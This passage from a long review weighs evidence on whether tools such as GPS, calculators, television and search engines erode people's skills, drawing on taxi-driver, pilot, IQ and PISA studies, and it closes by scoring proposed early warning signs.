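The effect may also depend on how people navigate. In *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy* (Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant, 2026), 45 people walked two routes repeatedly over three days. Habitual users of navigation systems learned the routes less well, but only if they normally relied on a map-based strategy. They also learned less about the overall layout, but only if they walked with a mobile map. Because each finding holds for only part of a small sample, both need to be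 replicated before anyone relies on them.

*Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018) is the closest thing to a trial of long-term use. Seventeen people agreed to navigate with GPS glasses for three months, while sixteen others walked without GPS. Both groups navigated a virtual city before and after, and the study found no effect of the glasses on how well they did it without the map. However, the researchers chose the groups partly by who was willing to wear the glasses, and people used them as instructed while walking or cycling for an average of only about 15 hours. A study of so little use could easily miss the effect of ten years of driving with GPS.

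The team also scanned people's brains and reported weaker connections between the hippocampus and some other regions in the GPS group. For the right hippocampus, six of 63 connections showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about three. Fajnerová and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

### London taxi drivers

News stories about GPS and the brain often mention London's taxi drivers, who practise navigation far more than most people. To get a licence, they must learn more than 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which often takes four years, according to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*. *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain* notes that the rear part of the hippocampus is larger in licensed drivers than in other people, and larger still in those who have driven for longer.

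That comparison could not show whether training enlarged the hippocampus or people with a large one became taxi drivers. To find out, Woollett and Maguire scanned trainees before and after training (*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, 2011). Those who qualified gained grey matter in the rear hippocampus, but those who failed and people who never trained did not. This is good evidence that learning the layout of a huge city can change an adult's brain.

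The trainees gained tissue through years of unusually intense study. Someone who never does that study has not lost any, so the finding does not show that GPS shrinks the hippocampus. A larger rear hippocampus is also not simply healthier. The front part was smaller in taxi drivers, and smallest in those with the longest careers. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, taxi drivers also recalled fewer new word pairs than other people.

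*Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers* (2024), by Vishal Patel and colleagues, used US death certificates to compare deaths from Alzheimer's disease, rather than brain size, across 443 occupations. The disease accounted for 1.03% of taxi drivers' deaths and 0.91% of ambulance drivers', the lowest shares of any occupation, according to epocrates' *Lower Alzheimer's disease mortality observed among taxi and ambulance drivers* (2024). But an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that people with good spatial skills may be more likely to take up these jobs and stay in them, and thought it premature to tell drivers to turn off their satnavs to prevent dementia. The researchers called the findings "hypothesis generating", according to BMJ Group's *Alzheimer's disease deaths lowest among taxi and ambulance drivers* (2024). The study did not compare GPS users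 with non-users.

### Airline pilots

Pilots make a better test of skill loss than drivers, because they all had to master manual flying before relying on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft, and only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids turned off.

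The researchers tested hand skills and thinking skills separately. To test hand skills, they had pilots steer by their basic instruments along a route already in the computer. To test thinking skills, they had pilots navigate without the computer, using radio beacons and charts, and notice when instruments failed. A copilot carried out orders but gave no advice.

| Skill | Task without automation | Serious errors |
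|---|---|---|
| Hand | Staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hand | Holding altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Hand | Holding speed during arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Thinking | Navigating to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Thinking | Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Thinking | Identifying where to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Thinking | Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

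Only one pilot navigated the whole sequence without a serious error. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them. They had not forgotten the procedure, since nearly all of them could still work the radio equipment.

They also struggled when instruments failed. Casner and colleagues had secretly disabled the system that warns of such failures. When the altimeter went wrong, every pilot remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

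These results do not prove that automation caused the errors. Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, or a group who still navigated by hand, and the thinking tasks may simply have been harder. However, in 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same difference when they trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them from flying for four months. The pilots' hand skills held up well, but their thinking skills declined significantly. The skill-decay meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues also found greater losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

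Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing, and so lost practice that others got by watching it. That would fit Salomon and colleagues' view that a tool's lasting effects depend on how mindfully people use it. But a pilot who daydreams during the test may make mistakes even if the skill is intact.

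Hand-flying skills also fade without practice. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues found that pilots' control of a large jet was related to how much they had flown very recently. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a larger test, in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. These results need not contradict those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while the 2016 test also measured smaller deviations.

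Regulators responded to early research on forgetting by limiting how long pilots can go without flying. Under the rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers. The limit for flying by instruments, which demands more thinking, is six months. These rules don't affect pilots who fly every week while a computer navigates. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation to practise, but none of the 16 pilots had been practising navigation by radio beacon alone.

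Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise more, especially the thinking skills. The way they practise probably matters too, because pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airline handled the failures no better than those who hadn't. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

### Forgetting how to write a character

Chinese speakers who type face a similar problem. Some now find that they know which character they want but cannot write it by hand, which researchers call character amnesia. Many type a word's pronunciation and pick the character from a list, so they need to recognise the character but not remember its strokes, whereas typing in an alphabetic language still requires the writer to spell.

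In a survey published by the *China Youth Daily* in 2013, 98.9% of 2,517 respondents said they had forgotten how to write a character. That is a poor measure of how common the problem is, since someone who had forgotten one character in ten years would also say yes. *Reassessing the Evidence of Chinese "Character Amnesia"* (2019) argues that most of the evidence offered until then was unreliable or invalid. The best measurement comes from *Character amnesia in Chinese handwriting* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which analysed a large database of handwriting and found that college students in mainland China forgot how to write a character about 5.6% of the time.

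Nobody has a comparable figure from before computers. Learning to write thousands of characters takes years of practice, and people must have forgotten some of them even when they wrote everything by hand. Phonetic typing is a plausible cause of additional forgetting, but the 5.6% includes forgetting from all causes.

### How far the losses spread

Each of these losses seems mostly limited to the steps the tool takes over. A student who cannot write a character can still recognise it. The pilots could still handle an aircraft after losing track of its position. Among the 13 Montreal drivers who returned, scores on verbal memory, visual memory and non-verbal reasoning did not change over the three years, though a modest decline could go undetected in a group that small.

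The best evidence that GPS might affect more than navigation concerns closely related abilities. *How is GPS used?* cites work by Ruginski and colleagues in which frequent GPS users were worse at mentally rotating shapes and at imagining a scene from another viewpoint. People use those skills for more than navigation, so a loss would matter. But the study could not show whether the heavy GPS use or the weak skills came first.

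McKinlay's warning that people must use their navigation skills or lose them was therefore partly right. GPS users often learn less about the places they pass through, but the evidence that years of use make them worse at learning new places is weak and inconsistent. There is even less reason to think GPS damages memory or reasoning in general.

How much a narrow loss of skill matters depends on where the person is when the tool fails. Older drivers who used GPS drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for those who did not. Morrissey and colleagues recommend GPS for people with poor wayfinding ability because it may help them stay mobile. A wrong turn usually delays such a driver by a few minutes. Inuit travellers in northern Canada traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and stars, and Dahmani and Bohbot note that the direct route on a GPS screen may not be safe there. If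 the device breaks down, someone who has not learned the older methods could die.

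## Population test scores and the fear of general decline

Most of the alarms included the claim that people would think worse in general. If a tool used by nearly everyone had that effect, average scores on tests of general ability should fall. Armies, schools and governments have given such tests for about a century, and scores rose for most of that time.

### A century of rising scores

Psychologists call this rise of about three IQ points per decade the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Test publishers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so three points is 0.2 standard deviations. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that scores worldwide rose by about 30 points between 1909 and 2013.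 An average score in 2013 would have been at about the 98th percentile in 1909.

Researchers can detect the rise in two ways. They can compare scores on old and new editions of a test. Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so if scores are rising, people will do better on an old edition than on a new one. Researchers can also compare children born in different years who took the same edition. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g*, used both methods on 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999, and found a rise with both.

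It is less clear that people became more intelligent. The worldwide gains were larger for solving unfamiliar problems (35 points) than for using acquired knowledge (25 points). In Louisville, gains on each part of the test were not proportional to how closely that part tracks general ability. Some researchers therefore call the Flynn effect "hollow", meaning that people got better at particular kinds of question. If they are right, the rise in scores is weaker evidence against the critics, because growing familiarity with puzzles could have hidden a decline in other abilities.

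The scores begin more than 450 years after Gutenberg, so they cannot be used to test the earliest fears about print. They are more relevant to radio and television, which spread while scores were rising. The oldest Louisville children were born in 1956, when most American homes already had a television, and verbal scores were higher among children born later. This pattern is hard to reconcile with Marie Winn's claim about verbal ability, at least if the claim is applied to a whole generation.

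But a rising average rules out only a harm large enough to outweigh everything that was pushing scores up, such as better schooling and nutrition. Italy's switch to digital television lowered pupils' scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, equivalent to 1.5 IQ points. The Flynn effect, at three points per decade, would have offset that loss in five years.

### Norway's reversal

More recently, scores have started to fall in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found reversals in seven European countries. Norway has unusually good data because its army tested nearly all young men. Average scores there rose between the 1962 and 1975 birth cohorts, then fell through the 1991 cohort.

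One proposed explanation was genetic. If less able parents had more children, average ability would fall, and improvements in health and education might have hidden the fall for decades. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explain that they tested this by comparing brothers. Being born later does not give a younger brother worse genes, so a genetic decline should appear between families but not within them.

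Their first comparison adjusted for birth order, because later-born children typically score lower. Within families, scores rose and then fell, with a turning point around 1975, but the fall was substantially smaller than the one between families. The second comparison used families whose first two children were boys. It also adjusted for the tendency of very high or low scorers to have brothers closer to the average, for changes over time in the gap between first and second sons, and for missing scores. Missing scores had become more common among men with low-scoring brothers, which had made the decline look smaller than it was. With these adjustments, the trends within and between families matched.

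In the original paper, *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg do not identify the environmental cause. It could be anything that changed over the years and affected a younger brother differently from an older one, such as schools, television or calculators.

The dates rule out the web and smartphones as the original cause of the decline. Men born in 1975 turned 18 in 1993, before most households had the web, and even those born in 1991 turned 18 in 2009, when few teenagers had smartphones. Television remains a possible cause, since commercial cable channels lowered some Norwegian conscripts' scores.

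The test may also have become outdated. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to fall sharply in the mid-1990s. Storsve and colleagues, whom it cites, attribute this partly to people using digital tools for calculation and partly to outdated vocabulary questions. Weaker arithmetic would be a real loss of a narrow skill, but not knowing words that have gone out of use does not mean that conscripts think any worse.

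Reasoning scores fell more recently in Germany. Oberleiter and colleagues compared 15-year-olds in 2012, 2018 and 2022 on a test of completing sequences of geometric figures. Scores fell by 0.34 to 0.38 standard deviations over the decade. Most of the fall came before 2018, so the pandemic cannot have caused most of it. The researchers speculate that phones and computers left children less time for puzzles, drawing and reading maps.

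However, the large fall came between the 2012 test, which the German students took on paper, and the next one, which they took on a computer. The researchers checked statistically whether the questions still measured the same ability in the same way, and found no problem. Such a check can show if some questions have become harder relative to others, but it can miss a change that makes them all slightly harder.

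### Adults and fifteen-year-olds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs two large international surveys of skills. One tests adults aged 16 to 65, and the other, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), tests 15-year-olds. Both measure reading and mathematics, and PISA also measures science, so they are closer to schoolwork than an IQ test is.

The OECD published the latest adult results in December 2024. Its *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the 2023 results of 27 countries and economies with their results six to eleven years earlier. Literacy rose in two, fell in 11 and did not clearly change in 14. Numeracy rose in eight, fell in seven and did not clearly change in 12. In most countries, literacy scores fell among the lowest-scoring tenth of adults and rose among the top tenth, according to the OECD's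 *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024).

Migration and ageing explain some of the decline. Austria's literacy score fell by 11.9 points, but would have fallen by only 5.6 if the mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds had stayed the same. This adjustment made less difference in most countries. The test had also changed. It included more digital texts, and tablets replaced laptops and paper, though the OECD's trials suggested that results were comparable across devices.

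PISA's 2025 round tested 760,000 students. OECD (2026) reports that average scores in its member countries had fallen since 2015 by 28 points in reading and 22 points in mathematics. Students typically gain about 20 points in a year of school. The standard deviation is close to 100 points in many countries, so a 28-point fall would put the average student of 2025 at about the 39th percentile of students in 2015.

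Scores in reading, mathematics and science fell at different times. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, reading peaked around 2012, while mathematics stayed near its 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. Science has fallen by only about 7 points since 2015 and was stable between 2022 and 2025, while reading fell by 14 points. If students had become worse at thinking in general, scores in all three subjects should have fallen at about the same time.

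The table shows the only two countries where adult literacy clearly rose and the four where it fell most. The two surveys use different scales, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable between them. The OECD advises caution about Poland's adult results because many people there gave unusual patterns of answers.

| Country | Adult literacy, change between surveys | Reading at 15, trend from 2015 to 2025 |
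|---|---|---|
| Finland | +15 | −55 |
| Denmark | +9 | −39 |
| New Zealand | −21 | −12 |
| Korea | −23 | −14 |
| Lithuania | −28 | −9 |
| Poland | −31 | −29 |

If a technology had weakened everyone's reading, adults' scores in Finland and Denmark should have fallen along with students' scores. A technology that harmed only people who grew up with it could have lowered just the students' scores, but literacy also rose among Finns aged 16 to 24, many of whom had been 15 while Finnish PISA scores were falling. The adult and student results may differ partly because an interviewer supervises each adult, whereas students take PISA at school and have little reason to try hard.

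### Rival explanations for the fall in reading

The OECD suggests that many small causes combined to lower students' reading scores, and it rejects any single explanation. Some of the causes may lie in schools. Teachers in 2024 reported spending 16% of class time keeping order, up from 13% in 2018. The share of fourth graders who missed school at least once every other week also rose, from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

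The pandemic cannot explain why reading scores began to fall after 2012, although it fits the timing of the drop in mathematics better. The length of school closures also poorly predicts how scores changed. Sweden did not close its schools in the first months of the pandemic, yet its reading score fell by about 21 points, while Costa Rica closed them for around 20 weeks and saw no significant change.

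Migration does not explain the overall decline either, according to the OECD's analysis of changes in who takes the test. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from advantaged families and by 4 among those from disadvantaged families. One would expect the opposite if the main cause were a growing number of poorer newcomers.

Students may also be trying less hard. In most countries they reported putting less effort into the test than in 2018 or 2022. The share who rushed through simple statements and got them wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. Part of the fall in scores could therefore reflect lower effort rather than lower ability.

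There is less evidence that students tire sooner. PISA randomly assigns students to take reading in the first or second hour. If students could no longer concentrate for as long, reading scores should have fallen more among those who took it second. In most countries they did not, and the decline was often steeper among students who took reading first, according to the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*. Giving the same answer to contradictory statements about feeling lonely and making friends easily is a sign of not reading the questions, and students were slightly less likely to do this than in 2018.

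Part of the case for blaming phones and other digital devices is that success rates on the reading test fell fastest on tasks with longer texts, as Nicholas Carr would have predicted. Students whose classmates were distracted by devices also did worse, but a disorderly class may have both more distraction and worse teaching. Even if devices caused the lower scores, a phone that interrupts a lesson can stop a student from learning the material without weakening their ability to reason.

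Generative AI became widely available after the 2022 round, so it could have contributed only to the most recent part of the fall. Students who said they did not use it to draft writing assignments scored higher than those who said they did, but struggling writers may be more likely to use it.

### Separating one technology from everything else

A national trend in test scores cannot show how much phones affect those scores. Suppose a country's average reading score falls by 20 points between 2012 and 2020. Over the same years, nearly every teenager gets a smartphone and schools spend less time on reading. Phones might have caused the whole drop or none of it. They might even have raised scores by 5 points while the cut in reading time lowered them by 25. Testing more students would not help, because nearly all of them experienced both changes.

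Now suppose half the districts got mobile internet in 2012 and the rest in 2016, while the cuts affected all of them equally. By 2016, scores have fallen by 12 points in the first group and 9 in the second. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, four years of mobile internet lowered scores by about 3 points, and the other 9 points of the first group's decline had a different cause.

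The television studies made the same kind of comparison. This method would miss harm that reached every district at once, for example if publishers shortened the texts in every schoolbook because teenagers with phones had stopped finishing long ones.

### Which broad claims remain plausible

Radio and television probably did not make people much worse at reasoning overall. Average IQ scores had risen by 30 points by 2013, so if radio and television had lowered them by ten points, other influences would have had to raise them by 40. The adult surveys also provide little evidence that the web has made adults generally worse at reading and calculating. In nearly all countries with earlier data, literacy scores in 2023 were within 20 points of their 1990s level, which the OECD describes as relatively stable.

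Other improvements could have hidden smaller harms. Abilities that these tests barely measure, such as remembering a book a year later, may also have declined. The students who took PISA in 2025 were born around 2009 and grew up with smartphones, so their results may reveal effects that did not appear in people who first used them as adults.

Technology may well have caused part of the recent declines. Phones spread during the years when reading scores fell, and time on a phone could easily displace the practice people need to read long texts. But phones spread as widely in Britain and Japan, where reading scores fell by only about 7 points in a decade, as in Norway, where they fell by 60. If phones did contribute, their effect must depend heavily on how people use them or on what schools and families do, and we cannot tell from national averages whether phones account for 5% of the decline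 or half of it.

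## Which early signs predicted real effects

Because national averages cannot isolate the effect of one technology, the conclusions below rest mainly on classroom trials, natural experiments, comparisons of readers with non-readers, and tests of people without the tool.

| Technology | Narrow claim and verdict | Broad claim and verdict | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Particular memory skills will fade: some did, but the size is unknown and the harm slight | Memory in general will fade: overblown, tentatively | Weak (Scribner and Cole; Smalle and colleagues; Lord) |
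| Print | Trained memory will decline: unresolved | Learning as a whole will decline: unresolved | Very weak (Yates; Blair) |
| Calculators | Arithmetic will suffer: warranted for fluency, partly through changed teaching | Mathematical thinking will suffer: overblown, at least over a school trial | Strong for trials, moderate for the cause of the decline (Ellington; Loveless; LeFevre and colleagues) |
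| Television | Verbal ability will fall: overblown as a rule, warranted in some places | Reasoning and attention will fall: overblown for reasoning, unproven for attention | Strong for test scores, weak for attention (Gentzkow and Shapiro; Caria and colleagues; McBee and colleagues) |
| Search engines | People will forget what they can look up: true within a session, unproven over years | Deep reading and concentration will fade: unproven, with little reason to expect a large loss | Moderate for an hour, weak for years (Schooler and Storm; Altamura and colleagues) |
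| GPS | Navigation skill will fade: partly right, since users learn less about their routes | Memory and reasoning will fade: no good evidence | Weak for lasting effects (Dahmani and Bohbot; Yavuz and colleagues) |

None of the broad fears has proved warranted, and calculators are the only technology with a narrow loss that is both clear and widespread. Television and GPS are partial cases. A forecaster would want to know whether any early sign set these three apart.

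### What the critic named and what the tool does

Critics who worried about one skill, such as arithmetic or navigation, made more accurate predictions than critics who feared for the mind as a whole. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, offer a reason. They distinguish skills, which people learn for particular tasks, from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention, which support many tasks. Training programmes aimed at basic abilities mostly improve performance only on the trained task. If these abilities are so hard to improve, offloading tasks to technology may not weaken them much either.

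The inference isn't certain, because something that is hard to improve, such as eyesight, can be easy to damage. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar effect. A tool that led schools to teach less might therefore do some general harm indirectly.

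Narrow claims are also more likely to come true, because less has to go wrong. Naming a specific ability does not distinguish one technology from another, since Thamus named recall as plainly as McKinlay named navigation. Some recent warnings combine narrow and broad claims. The philosopher Richard Heersmink (2024) writes in *Use of large language models might affect our cognitive skills* that these models could impoverish "our own writing and thinking skills".

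Theories of practice suggest a different sign, which is that the tool carries out the step that builds the skill. *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) shows why "it helps with arithmetic" is too coarse a description to tell whether a tool does this. People who calculate with pen and paper do most of the computing in their heads and use the written numerals to support working memory. On an abacus, moving the beads is the computation, so person and tool do it together. With a pocket calculator, the person only enters the problem.

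This sign fits the calculator results quite well. A calculator does the division, but the user still has to decide what to divide, and fluency fell while problem solving held up. But in most of the calculator trials, pupils had calculators and also kept practising on paper, and on average they lost nothing. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much unaided practice people will still get, as well as what the tool can do.

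Writing complicates the sign in another way. It took over storage, so Thamus reasonably expected memory to weaken, but it also created work that had not existed before. Heersmink describes someone drafting a paper who starts with a rough outline, fills in some details, revises the outline to fit them, and repeats this many times. Each step depends on what is already on the page. Thamus considered the mental work writing would remove but not the work it would add, which is much harder to foresee.

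Television performs no task for the viewer, so a forecaster who relied on this sign would have expected it to do no harm and would have missed the losses in Italy.

### When people meet the tool and how often they use it

Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) reports a direct test of whether prior mastery matters. The psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and her student Alexander Kmicikewycz had third graders spend a class period on multiplication. Some pupils worked out the answers themselves and others read them from a calculator, though everyone used a calculator for checking. Among pupils who knew few multiplication facts beforehand, those who read the answers from the calculator did worse on a later test. Among pupils who already knew some, the method made no difference.

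The calculator group also completed more problems and made fewer errors, so a teacher watching the lesson might well have preferred that method. Bjork and Bjork describe this pattern, in which smooth practice hides poor learning.

One class period is a short test, and other cases complicate the result. Children in England's Calculator-Aware project had calculators from the age of six and did well, because their teachers put so much effort into mental methods. Airline pilots had mastered navigation long before it was computerized, but nearly all of them made serious errors without the computer. Mastering a skill first seems to ensure that people learn it, but not necessarily that they keep it without practice. Cash and colleagues list the effect of initial skill on later decay as an open question.

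The pilots' problem was instead that they almost never navigated without the computer. Near-constant use may matter more than the kind of tool, and whether people use a tool that much depends partly on its physical design. Heersmink imagines a compass that works perfectly but weighs fifty kilograms. A hiker would have to leave it at home and so would keep practising other ways of finding north. Someone with a phone in their pocket has far fewer occasions to practise.

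This sign is hard to see early. In 1982 few American elementary teachers allowed calculators in lessons, so an observer then could not have recorded near-constant use. Search engines are also a problem for the sign, because they are now almost always within reach and nobody has shown a lasting loss of memory. This may be because people look up only certain kinds of fact and still get plenty of practice remembering conversations, faces and where they left their keys.

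### What users can learn from the tool, and whether anyone would notice a loss

In his Nautilus essay, Krakauer suggests asking whether people can learn how a tool works by using it. Expert slide rule users can put the tool aside once they have absorbed how it works, and cartographers memorise maps. People can't learn from a calculator in this way because, as IEET explains, its interface hides the procedure, which leaves them with nothing to recreate mentally.

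The sign distinguishes paper maps from GPS. Heersmink points out that someone who navigates a city with a map for long enough stops needing it, and in several experiments GPS users learned less about their surroundings than map users did. But the sign does not distinguish calculators from search engines, because the two are equally opaque, and it hardly applies to television. The pupils in the Calculator-Aware project also did not need to learn arithmetic from the machine, since they had teachers.

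Anyone who scores tools on "transparency" should say which meaning they intend. Krakauer means the share of a tool's workings that a user can reconstruct. Heersmink uses the word both for how little conscious attention the tool requires and for how easily the user understands the information it provides. A pocket calculator rates high on both of Heersmink's measures and low on Krakauer's.

Across the six technologies, losses were clearer where people were still tested without the tool, although a lack of such testing looks like a danger sign. Calculators have the clearest loss, even though schools went on testing arithmetic on paper. It is still uncertain whether drivers have lost anything by using GPS, and hardly anyone tests them without it.

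Researchers cannot confirm that a skill has declined if nobody measures it. The absence of a test is poor evidence that the skill is declining, but it is a good reason not to feel reassured when no decline is reported.

### What the tool displaces

A forecaster who looked for displacement would have expected harm from television, which took children's time without doing their thinking for them. Displacement also accounts for an effect of calculators that the classroom trials missed. Pupils lost practice partly because schools spent less time on arithmetic, and the calculator was a large part of the justification for that change.

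The two cases differ in how much a forecaster could have known. In 2008 nobody had measured what children in Italy and Britain would give up for new channels, and the results went in opposite directions. The American mathematics standards of 1989 stated that pencil-and-paper computation should no longer dominate lessons. Displacement is most useful as a sign when an institution announces what it intends to cut, because a forecaster then doesn't have to guess what will be displaced.

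### Poor guides

Warnings about radio were as strongly worded as those about any of the six technologies. Preston compared children's appetite for crime dramas to a chronic alcoholic's drinking, and a *New York Times* piece that Orben cites warned that the body could not "be kept up at the jazz rate forever". Eighteenth-century critics had worried about "reading mania" among novel readers. Concern about radio has since almost disappeared, and average IQ scores rose during the decades when it spread. One of the better-founded alarms, about calculators and arithmetic, included a demonstration by a small group of teachers outside a convention.

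A critic's prestige is hardly a better predictor. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's effect on children's behaviour just because the research lacked "straightforward, statistically validated" findings. That in effect asked readers to rely on the profession's authority. The parents and teachers who worried about arithmetic, and John Saxon, who sold textbooks, had less prestige than Plato but were closer to being right. Experience with the skill may be a better predictor than prestige. McKinlay, for example, knew a great deal about navigation, and his warning was at least partly correct.

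The moral tone of a warning is no better at predicting real effects. According to Orben, moral panics usually concern groups with little power, such as children, women or immigrants, while the critics seem to consider themselves immune. But critics who admit to being affected are not necessarily more reliable. Carr said he was affected, but his claim about deep reading remains unproven.

A forecaster who used novelty to predict when television would do harm would have picked the wrong decade. The most precise evidence of harm from television comes from Italy between 2008 and 2012, when television was familiar and public concern had moved on to the internet.

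Early experiments can make a technology's effects look larger or smaller than they are. The word-colour effect that made search engines look so powerful almost vanished when researchers repeated the experiment. Early calculator trials gave little cause for worry, but 17-year-olds' fractions scores then fell sharply in the 1990s.

### Scoring the signs

Suppose a forecaster scores the seven more promising signs against the five technologies, leaving out print, that have some verdict on the narrow claim. Fears about calculators, television and GPS count as warranted, though this is generous to the critics of television and GPS. Fears about writing and search engines count as unwarranted. A sign matches a case if it was present and the fear was warranted, or if it was absent and the fear was unwarranted.

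| Sign | Writing | Calculators | Television | Search | GPS | Matches | Matches if the GPS fear is overblown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic named one ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Tool displaces a more instructive activity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Users meet it before mastery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 | 4 |
| People use it almost every time | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 |
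| Users cannot learn its workings | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Nobody tests unaided performance | No | No | No | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Tool does the skill-building step | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |

The sign with perhaps the best theoretical support ranks last, but this reflects the scoring more than the theory, because a yes-or-no code leaves out how much practice people still get. Three matches are also unimpressive, since always predicting a loss would produce three. Near-constant use and hidden workings are coded the same way in every case, so these cases cannot show which of the two matters.

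If the GPS verdict changes, meeting the tool before mastering the skill rises from joint third to first among the early signs. Changing the verdict is easy to defend, because the largest test of wayfinding without GPS found no disadvantage for people who relied on it. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* goes further and argues that relying on Google Maps has no inherent downside, drawing on the philosopher Andy Clark's view that it makes no difference to the brain where or how things get done.

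The writing case could also be reclassified. Heersmink (2015), in *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement*, accepts that writing may have led people to lose the ability to remember long narratives, though he thinks the progress it allowed in science, law and literature far outweighs that loss. A coder who considers the loss large enough to matter would call the narrow fear warranted. Naming one ability would then match the outcome in all five cases, and displacement would fall to three.

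Some of the codes are as debatable as the verdicts. Reading drew boys in Yugoslavia away from years of learning to sing epics, and someone who values that training could code writing as a "yes" for displacement.

### Objections to the coding

Heersmink's dimensions raise a deeper objection, which is that "GPS" and "calculator" may be the wrong things to code. He describes the connection between a person and a tool along eight dimensions:

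- **Information flow:** whether information goes one way, both ways or round in repeated cycles, and how fast.
- **Reliability:** how dependably the person can get at the tool.
- **Durability:** how long and how often they use it.
- **Trust:** whether they take its information to be true.
- **Procedural transparency:** how little attention it takes to use.
- **Informational transparency:** how easily they understand what it tells them.
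- **Individualisation:** how far they have adapted it to themselves.
- **Transformation:** how far using it has changed their brain, their skills or the tool itself.

All eight dimensions are matters of degree, and all depend on the user as well as the tool. The GPS column in the table therefore covers both a driver who glances at the screen to see how two districts connect and one who just turns when told to, so a single "yes" cannot describe them both. Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions because he thinks prioritizing some encourages people to overlook the rest.

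He designed the dimensions to describe how closely a person and a tool work together, not to predict what happens when someone takes the tool away. A high score need not mean that the person would do worse without the tool. For example, a practised writer with a well-used notebook would score high on nearly every dimension, but no study has shown that such people have poor memories. One of the dimensions, trust, is a candidate sign missing from the table. It has experimental support, since Schooler and Storm found forgetting only when people had reason to rely on the saved file.

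Cecutti, Chemero and Lee (2021), in *Technology may change cognition without necessarily harming it*, dispute the early signs less than the conclusion that digital technology is harmful. They find no clear evidence that it does lasting damage to cognitive abilities, and suggest that it may instead be changing how people usually think.

Two of them, Cecutti and Lee, make the argument at more length in *Your smartphone is not making you dumber*. They point out that people in the saved-file experiments could still remember facts when they did not expect the computer to keep them, which shows that people's choices had changed rather than their abilities. They also think that phones may lower scores in experiments because the tasks are dull and a phone offers something better, in which case the problem is motivation. And people who offload still do mental work, such as turning a question into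 a search phrase and interpreting the results.

Their argument is persuasive for search engines, where the evidence of harm comes almost entirely from single sessions. It would probably change the GPS verdict too, since learning less about a route is not the same as becoming worse at learning routes. The argument is weaker for calculators, because Canadian undergraduates became less fluent on tests they took without one, so the difference was more than a preference for using the machine.

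Cecutti and Lee also go too far when they write that technology has reduced only the need for certain mental functions, "not our ability to execute them". Few researchers have measured that ability over years of use, so this claim is as hard to support as the fear that technology weakens it.

Even if everyone agreed on the verdicts, five cases would be too few to establish which signs work. A sign coded by coin toss would match the verdicts in at least four of the five cases about 19% of the time. With seven such independent signs, the chance that at least one would do so is about 77%. The real signs were even more likely to match, because whoever picks them already knows how calculators and television turned out and will naturally think of features that fit.

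A fairer test would fix the list of signs first, then apply it to technologies that weren't used to choose the list. Two people would separately code each technology for those signs, using only documents written before the outcomes were known. Spell-checkers and phonetic typing in Chinese are possible candidates, but a test also needs measurements from before the tool spread, and nobody has comparable ones for Chinese handwriting.

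## Trials of AI assistance that test people without it

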